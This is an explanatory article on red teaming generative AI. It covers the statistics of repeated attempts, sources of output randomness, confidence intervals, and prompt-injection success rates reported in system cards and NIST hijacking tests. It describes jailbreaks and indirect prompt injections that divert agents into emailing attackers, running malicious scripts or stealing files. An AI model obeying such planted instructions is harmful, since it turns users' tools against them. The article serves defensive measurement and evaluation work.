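# Repeated and Automated Red Teaming of Generative AI, and How Its Findings Become Risk Estimates

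## Why test a generative system more than once?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. It grew out of military war games, became an established part of cybersecurity, and has since spread to generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, images, sound or code on request. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise held up to that point.

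NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. In practice, most of the work is writing prompts. Researchers from CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found at DEF CON 2024 that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing with prompts, although people with a cybersecurity background still associated the term with breaking into networks.

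Much of this testing looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as searching or sending messages, as well as producing text. A prompt injection hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. NIST calls such attacks indirect prompt injection because they come from a third party rather than the system's user. Red teams also play ordinary users with no bad intent. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own operations, argues that harmful content is probably worse when a user runs into it by accident than when an attacker elicits it.

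A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which makes it easy to compare many models, but its items cover only the harms that somebody had already thought of. A red team can change its approach as it learns how a system behaves. It can also fit its tests to the setting where the system will run, which matters because the same model poses much greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a range of techniques on a model that accepts both text and images, and found the image input far easier to exploit than the text input, which a fixed set of text prompts would have missed. However, red teaming takes much more human effort than benchmarking, and its results are harder to compare.

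### Microsoft's argument of 2023

In August 2023, Microsoft's AI Red Team published lessons for security professionals, including that red teaming a generative system takes multiple attempts. In traditional red teaming, the team wrote, using the same tool or technique on the same input always produces the same output. Generative systems are probabilistic, so the same input may produce different outputs. Microsoft described this as a design choice that allows a wider range of creative output, but it makes testing harder because a prompt that causes no failure on the first attempt may cause one on a later attempt.

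In the talk *An age of experimentation*, Dullien (2026), a security researcher at OpenAI, described ordinary computers as deterministic most of the time. His example of an exception was row hammer, an attack that exploits disturbance errors in memory chips. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly write that traditional vulnerabilities are "usually reproducible". Ordinary software is still more predictable than a generative system, and developers have built their working habits on that predictability. Dullien pointed to the automated pipelines that test software once to see whether it still behaves as it did last time. If the software contains a language model, one clean run is much weaker evidence that it does.

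Microsoft says its team responded by running several rounds of red teaming within the same operation, investing in automation to test on a larger scale (it later released its tool, PyRIT, to the public), and setting up systematic measurement to quantify the extent of a risk. Measurement is needed because randomness also makes a success hard to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one harmful response does not show whether the prompt produces such responses often or hardly ever. CSET reports that the 2024 exercise at DEF CON required participants to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, whereas the previous year's event had accepted one-off finds.

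Some failures are visible only across many outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that described people at work but did not specify their gender. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would not have been evidence of bias, so the researchers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

### Attempts and rounds

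In the same post, Microsoft also pointed out that AI systems constantly change. Developers may, for example, revise the metaprompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Microsoft recommended multiple rounds of red teaming for this problem too, though it is separate from the first.

An attempt is one run of an attack or prompt against the system, ending in one output that counts as a success or not. A round is one campaign of testing against a fixed version of the system, usually followed by fixes and another round. Because outputs are random, testers need repeated attempts within a round even if the system never changes. When the system does change, they need a new round, and would need one even if every output were repeatable. Microsoft's later training text, *What is AI red teaming?*, comes closer to this distinction. It calls for "multiple attempts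 of the same test" and separately explains that a changed metaprompt means repeating the exercise, because only testing can show what the change did.

Confusing random variation between attempts with a change in the system leads to mistakes. Suppose a prompt succeeds in one attempt out of five, and the developer ships a fix that does nothing. Four times out of five, the prompt will fail on a single retest and the fix will seem to have worked. If the fix is real but testers pool attempts from before and after it, the resulting success rate describes neither version.

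Testers cannot always tell which version of a model they are testing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind an unchanged name, so what looks like one more attempt may be the first attempt of a new round. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" for tracking such changes. A round's results can also go out of date while the system stays the same. NIST notes that evaluations measure vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change once somebody develops a new attack.

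### Where the randomness comes from

A language model does not produce an answer in one piece. It works through a loop, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out in detail:

1. The model takes in all the text so far, including its instructions, the user's prompt and whatever it has already written. It processes this as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.
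2. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A higher score marks a more suitable next token.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
5. The chosen token joins the text, and the loop starts again.

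For a token i with score zᵢ, the softmax formula is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Raising it narrows the gaps between the scores and shifts probability from the top token to less likely ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

In a made-up example, someone sends a model a request that it ought to refuse, and the response can open in only two ways. At temperature 1, a word that begins a refusal has a probability of 98%, and a word that begins a compliant answer has a probability of 2%. The model's opening word is drawn at random with these probabilities, so a tester who sends the prompt once will most likely see a refusal and move on.

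The odds in favour of refusal are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. With two options, sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. The odds are therefore 2,401 to 1 (49²) at temperature 0.5 and 7 to 1 (√49) at temperature 2.

| Temperature | Refusal opens the answer | Compliant word opens the answer | Frequency of compliant openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 1 in 2,402 |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 1 in 50 |
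| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1 in 8 |

The first word influences the rest of the answer because the model computes the scores for every later token from text that includes the first word. But an answer can still open with a compliant word and turn into a refusal two sentences later. The per-attempt success probability, usually written p, is the chance that one attempt with a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in the output as a whole, so it need not equal the 2% in the example.

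Raising the temperature can make a model more or less safe, because it makes previously unlikely responses more likely. If a model complied 98% of the time, for example, a higher temperature would produce more refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found changes in both directions when they ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% across most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But many individual prompts became less likely to succeed as the temperature rose, while others went from a practically zero chance of success to slightly above it. A long series of attempts tends to catch prompts in the second group, which a single attempt tends to miss.

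Other settings can remove rare openings altogether. Many systems use top-p sampling, in which the decoder keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen total. If that total is 95%, the refusal in the example reaches it alone at temperature 1, so the decoder always discards the compliant word. At temperature 2 the refusal has a probability of only 87.5%, so the decoder can still choose the compliant word. A result from one set of decoding settings may therefore not hold under another.

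In an agent, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, given the same message, looks up an order in one run and escalates the case to a human in another. Each action changes the agent's next input, so the two runs diverge further.

Randomly sampled output can be reproduced. The decoder uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole sequence of numbers. The same model therefore gives the same output when the input, seed and computing conditions are the same, which helps testers find out what went wrong in a particular run. Testers still need repeated attempts with different seeds, because a hundred runs with one seed would produce the same output each time.

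### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

A tester could try to avoid the variation that sampling causes by turning sampling off, which is usually done by setting T = 0. The softmax formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example above it would produce a refusal opening on every attempt.

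A clean result at temperature zero would be reassuring only if the product also ran at temperature zero. If customers use it at temperature 1, one answer in 50 opens with the compliant word, and the test would miss it. Developers have reason to keep some randomness, because greedy decoding can make text repetitive.

Outputs can still vary at temperature zero. Part of the cause is that computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. According to a common explanation, the order varies because graphics chips run many calculations in parallel, and these finish in an unpredictable order.

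*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that this explanation is incomplete. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time, and so, normally, do the calculations a language model uses to score tokens. The variation comes from batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The order in which the server's software adds numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch, which in turn depends on how busy the server is. Individual users can't see or control this. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied, and the texts diverge from there.

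Horace He and colleagues sent one harmless prompt, a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team switched to calculations whose order does not depend on the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same. These calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

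How much this variation matters for red teaming depends on the prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. But a reworded refusal is still a refusal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that if a model strongly favors refusing, say with 98% probability, that probability would hardly change.

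Long outputs are more likely to vary between runs because they contain more places where two tokens can nearly tie. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested a small reasoning model, one that writes out its intermediate steps, using greedy decoding on different hardware and batch sizes. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Agents also have sources of variation that temperature settings don't affect, such as live web pages and databases whose contents change between runs.

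### Counting successes

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, where one example is enough to establish that a failure can happen. A red team needs numbers when someone wants to know how often the failure happens, or whether a fix has made it rarer. In its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guidance, asks for both "reproducible findings" and "measurable outcomes". When a system draws its outputs at random, another team can usually reproduce the rate of a failure rather than a particular sentence.

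A judge decides whether each output is a success for the attacker. The judge can be a panel of experts, a script that searches for certain phrases, or a second language model. Testers use the judge's verdicts to compute the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that they met in the test. A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, typically one harmful request, and testers may make many attempts at it. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

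ASR@k is the share of goals met at least once within k attempts. (Chouldechova and colleagues call this "Top-1 of K".) Suppose a red team attempts each of 100 goals ten times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The share of successful attempts is 4% however the successes are distributed, but ASR@10 is 5% if they all fall on the same five goals and 40% if they fall on 40 different goals.

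## How often does a later attempt succeed after a first one fails?

Most plain harmful requests get the same verdict every time, but a sizeable minority do not. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 such requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged each response to be a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

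Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests had 20 responses that did not all receive the same label. These figures combine results from four temperatures, but a product may run at only one. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and varied only the seed, fewer labels changed.

| Model | Labels changed, temperature 0 (5 responses) | Labels changed, temperature 1 (5 responses) | Labels changed, all temperatures (20 responses) |
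|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The number of responses matters as well as the temperature. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five responses will all be refusals in 77% of tests, and the model will seem to refuse consistently. With twenty responses, this happens in only 36% of tests.

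Many label changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, so a changed label does not always mean that a safeguard failed. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%. The judge also occasionally gave different labels to identical texts, so some changes did not come from the tested model.

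Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to the models having no clear line on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Copyright requests therefore account for much of the overall rate, although hacking requests were also unstable often enough to matter.

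Higher temperatures made the labels less stable without making the models more compliant. Across the four models, compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0% of responses), possibly because the models wrote less coherent text at that setting. A tester who tracked only the average compliance rate would have seen an improvement, even though a second attempt was more likely to turn out differently from the first.

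Larsen also checked how well one response represents several. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single response matched the most common label among five in 90.3% of cases. That test is useful for learning how a model usually behaves, but an attacker needs only one success. If a model refuses a request in 19 of 20 attempts, the majority label is "refusal", but the attacker still gets an answer on the other attempt.

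Of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model, 454 (13%) produced compliance at least once in 20 attempts. Larsen calculated that the median number of attempts an attacker should expect to need in those 454 pairings was two, and 69% yielded compliance within five. Repetition thus tended to succeed quickly or not at all, though 20 attempts will usually miss a rare failure by the model. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 times.

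These results come from small models and requests that used no attack techniques. Larsen notes that results may differ for larger models and for requests written as jailbreaks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the chance that both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

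P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one success is 9.6%. Over a hundred attempts, that chance rises to 63.4%.

| Per-attempt probability (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

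When k × p is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k × p, so ten attempts at 1% give almost a 10% chance. As k grows, the chance rises more slowly, because more of the successes fall in series that already contain one. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get the first success, which is 100 attempts when p is 1%, but more than a third of attackers who make 100 attempts at that rate will still have no success.

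The formula assumes that every attempt has the same p and that no attempt affects another. This fairly describes someone who sends the same prompt to the same version of a system, each time in a new conversation. If p is 1%, the hundredth attempt still has a 1% chance after 99 failures. The assumption does not hold if the provider suspends an account after several suspicious requests, or if the attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

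Prompt injection also lets attackers make many attempts, since one planted text can reach many agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, reaching every agent that summarises them. If a thousand agents each had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker would have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. However, attackers do not always have that many attempts. Anthropic points out that they usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

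### Why an average probability misleads

Testers rarely know p for a single prompt. They usually have an average over many prompts, and putting that average into the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed when p varies between prompts. Suppose that half the prompts in a test have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. Ten attempts will succeed at least once on 89% of the vulnerable prompts and on none of the others, or 45% of all prompts. The average p is 0.1, for which the formula gives 65%. With 100 attempts the formula gives practically 100%, but the true figure cannot exceed 50% for any number of attempts.

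When p varies between prompts, applying the formula to the average p overstates the share that succeed within k attempts, because an increase in p adds less where p is already high. With ten attempts, a prompt with a p of 0.2 is 24 percentage points more likely to succeed at least once than a prompt at the average of 0.1, but a prompt with a p of 0 is 65 points less likely. The curve is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the formula gives the highest possible share for a given average p, and unequal probabilities can only lower it. The lowest possible share is the average p itself, which occurs if every prompt succeeds either always or never, so that retrying changes nothing.

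When prompts have different probabilities of success, each failure is also evidence that a prompt's probability is low. In a set of 100 prompts with the same split, the first attempt succeeds on ten, on average. Of the 90 left, 40 are vulnerable, and the second attempt succeeds on eight of them. The success rate drops from 10% to 8.9%, even though no prompt has changed, because a larger share of the remaining prompts never work. After ten failed attempts, about 55 prompts are left, about five of them vulnerable, and the next attempt succeeds on just 1.9%.

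### What happened in real tests

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST measured how repetition affects prompt injection. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, an open-source framework that simulates settings such as an office and a bank. It tried to divert the agent to five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

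With one attempt at each attack, the average success rate across the five tasks was 57%. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. Of the 43% of cases in which a single attempt failed, a little over half would therefore have succeeded by the 25th. A fifth of cases withstood all 25 attempts, whereas fewer than one in a billion would have done so if every attempt in every case had a 57% chance of success.

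Some of the variation in success rates came from differences between tasks. In CAISI's breakdown, the agent often obeyed the instruction to download and run a malicious script but seldom obeyed the one to steal files, so the 57% average describes neither task well. Cases where every attempt failed may still have been vulnerable, since an attack with a 1% chance of success would fail 25 times in a row 78% of the time. The experiment also does not show how well a better-written attack would have worked, which CAISI investigated separately.

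A test of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered more attempts, up to 100. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used attacks that had worked on several models, chosen from a public contest in which thousands of expert red teamers took part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's testing, describes how Gray Swan measured success over repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

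| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if every p were 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula was roughly right at ten attempts but far off at 100, so a team that stopped at ten might have wrongly trusted it for 100. Some easy cases still remained after ten attempts. Of the cases where the first ten attempts all failed, 44% had a success within the next 90. A constant success rate of about 0.65% per attempt, roughly a seventh of the rate on the first attempt, would produce that result.

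In a benchmark with a pool of attacks, a new attempt may use a different attack on the same target instead of repeating the last one. The success probability then depends on both the attack chosen and the tokens the model samples. The formula still applies if the attacker picks at random each time, but the result doesn't measure the effect of resending a single prompt.

How much repetition helps an attacker also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment, the attackers failed in all 200 attempts.

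### Many successes in a few places

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, allows a more direct check. For several tests, it gives both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. We can use the share as the average p in the formula to predict how many scenarios would have had at least one success if all had been equally vulnerable. The table shows this prediction for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models could reason at length before they acted, and neither had the extra safeguards of Anthropic's products.

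| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
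| Browser use, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The prediction is too high in every row. The computer-use test of Opus 5 is the extreme case. There, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and in none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the measured rate in any scenario.

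Progress can also look different depending on the measure. In the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. Opus 5 is much harder to break in one attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario still succeeds in a third of them.

Safeguards can have the same uneven effect. In computer-use tests Anthropic published in 2025, extra safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but with 200 attempts the success rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The increase may well be noise, but there is no sign that the safeguards helped against a persistent attacker. A defence that blocks a third of attempts at random only makes the attacker try a little longer. To protect a scenario against hundreds of attempts,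 a defence has to bring p close to zero in that scenario.

### When success is rare

At very low success rates, the formula can be accurate over a short series even if the probabilities are unequal. The July system card also reports results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which has 1,130 prompt injection attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

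| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 if all p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | not given | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | not given | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The prediction is far too high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest single-attempt rate in the table, and much closer for the Claude models. For Fable 5.1, most or all of the remaining gap comes from rounding. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. Using that rate, the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, which match the measured rates. With so few successes, chance could also have affected the measured rates substantially.

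The match can be close even if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, because when k × p is small, the chance of success grows almost in a straight line in every scenario, and so does the average. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 0.3% of coding cases and none of those that involved other tools. These differences would show up in a longer series. If all the computer-use cases are alike, a success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.28%, which would give attackers a 94% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, compared with no chance where p really is zero.

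Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios and changed the set-up between the July and September tests, so the rise in the figures for Opus 5 does not mean that the model became weaker. In the September test, safety filters were active and passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answered them in place of Opus 5.

A p of zero holds only for the attacks that somebody has tried. For the coding tests, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that it had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. The September card reports that 0.3% of Shade's attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, breaking seven scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. With the same 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 19.5% of attempts and broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this test as very generous to the attacker, which was trained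 on the scenarios used to score it. Still, the new attacker broke at least 29 scenarios that had withstood 200 attempts from the old one.

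## How many attempts are enough, and what does a clean result show?

How many attempts a tester needs depends on what the test is for. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, but estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 attempts. Three attempts are often enough to learn that the model usually refuses the prompt.

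### Detecting a failure

As shown above, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attempts.

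| Failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts to find, so the tester has to decide in advance on the rarest failure worth finding. The resulting number of attempts is a maximum, because a tester who only wants to know whether the failure can happen may stop at the first success.

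### Reading a clean result

After n attempts without a success, the tester can solve the same equation for p instead of n. The highest rate that would still have produced a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is 2.996, almost 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small n. For ten clean attempts, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. In CAISI's hijacking test, a case that withstood all 25 attempts could still have had a success probability of up to 11%.

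The bound means that if p were above 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of occurring. This is different from a 95% chance that p is below 3/n.

Kaur applies the exact formula to public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so if a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the upper bound on its harmful-output rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get a clean result 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would get it 95% of the time. If a developer reports "no harmful outputs" without the bound, readers can't tell these cases apart.

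Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

The more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely and treats releasing the worse model as 100 times as serious as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, the regulator needs 915 clean attempts if the worse rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

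### Estimating a rate

Once some attempts have succeeded, the natural estimate of p is p̂, the share of attempts that succeeded. A 95% confidence interval adds a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of tests. The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). If two of 100 attempts succeed, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate cannot be negative. If no attempts succeed, it shrinks to a single point at zero, although the test has not proved that success is impossible.

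Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated data with known success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They contain it much less often when successes are rare. When the true rate p is 1%, 37% of 100-attempt tests record no successes, and each of those tests produces an interval that misses p.

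Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative. The textbook method calculates the margin of error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead looks for every true rate p that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from p itself. This leads to a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

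For two successes in 100 attempts, the interval's centre is (0.02 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384, or 3.8%, and the margin is 3.2 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.55% to 7.0%, so its upper end is about 13 times its lower end. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Kaur recommends, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider. Here it runs from 0.24% to 7.0%.

The relative precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number of successes. When the success rate p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1 ÷ √(number of successes), or 71% for two successes and 10% for 100. Measuring a 1% rate to within a fifth therefore takes about 9,500 attempts, which produce around 95 successes.

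A tester who stops at the first success should not estimate p as one divided by the number of attempts. Lucky early successes inflate this estimate, which averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about p before the test. The data turn it into a posterior, which describes what the tester should believe afterwards. For successes and failures, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose mean is a ÷ (a + b). After s successes in n attempts, the posterior is:

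Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After two successes in 100 attempts, it becomes Beta(3, 99). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. If the prior is right, the tester can say that p has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which a confidence interval does not allow.

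When no attempt has succeeded, the prior has much more influence. The table shows three testers who each make 300 attempts without a success. One starts with the uniform prior, one expects a rate of around 2% from experience with similar systems, and one is confident that the system is very safe.

| Prior | Mean before the test | 95% upper bound before | Mean after 300 clean attempts | 95% upper bound after |
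|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 4.7% | 0.50% | 1.2% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.08% | 0.23% |

The confident tester's final bound is about a quarter of the one from the uniform prior, but nearly all of the difference comes from the prior, since the test lowered the bound only from 0.30% to 0.23%. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the data, not prior beliefs, determine the error bars. An informative prior can be reasonable if it is based on earlier measurements, but a developer who reports only the final 0.23% would be presenting an assumption as a test result.

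*Don’t Pass@𝑘* also describes a version of the method that allows more than two outcomes. Each response gets one of several labels, such as refusal or partial answer, so testers do not have to count partial answers as either successes or failures.

### Labelling a prompt

Larsen's study of refusals, described above, also examined how many responses it takes to classify a prompt by the model's usual behaviour. For each prompt, Larsen drew smaller sets from Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses and checked how often the most common label in the smaller set matched the most common label in all 20. The labels matched in 92.5% of cases with one response, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment.

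These figures are somewhat inflated because Larsen compared the smaller sets with the 20 responses that included them. A set of all 20 would always match. The match rate also depends on temperature. When compared with five responses at the same temperature, one response matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero, but three responses matched in only 94.8% at temperature 1.

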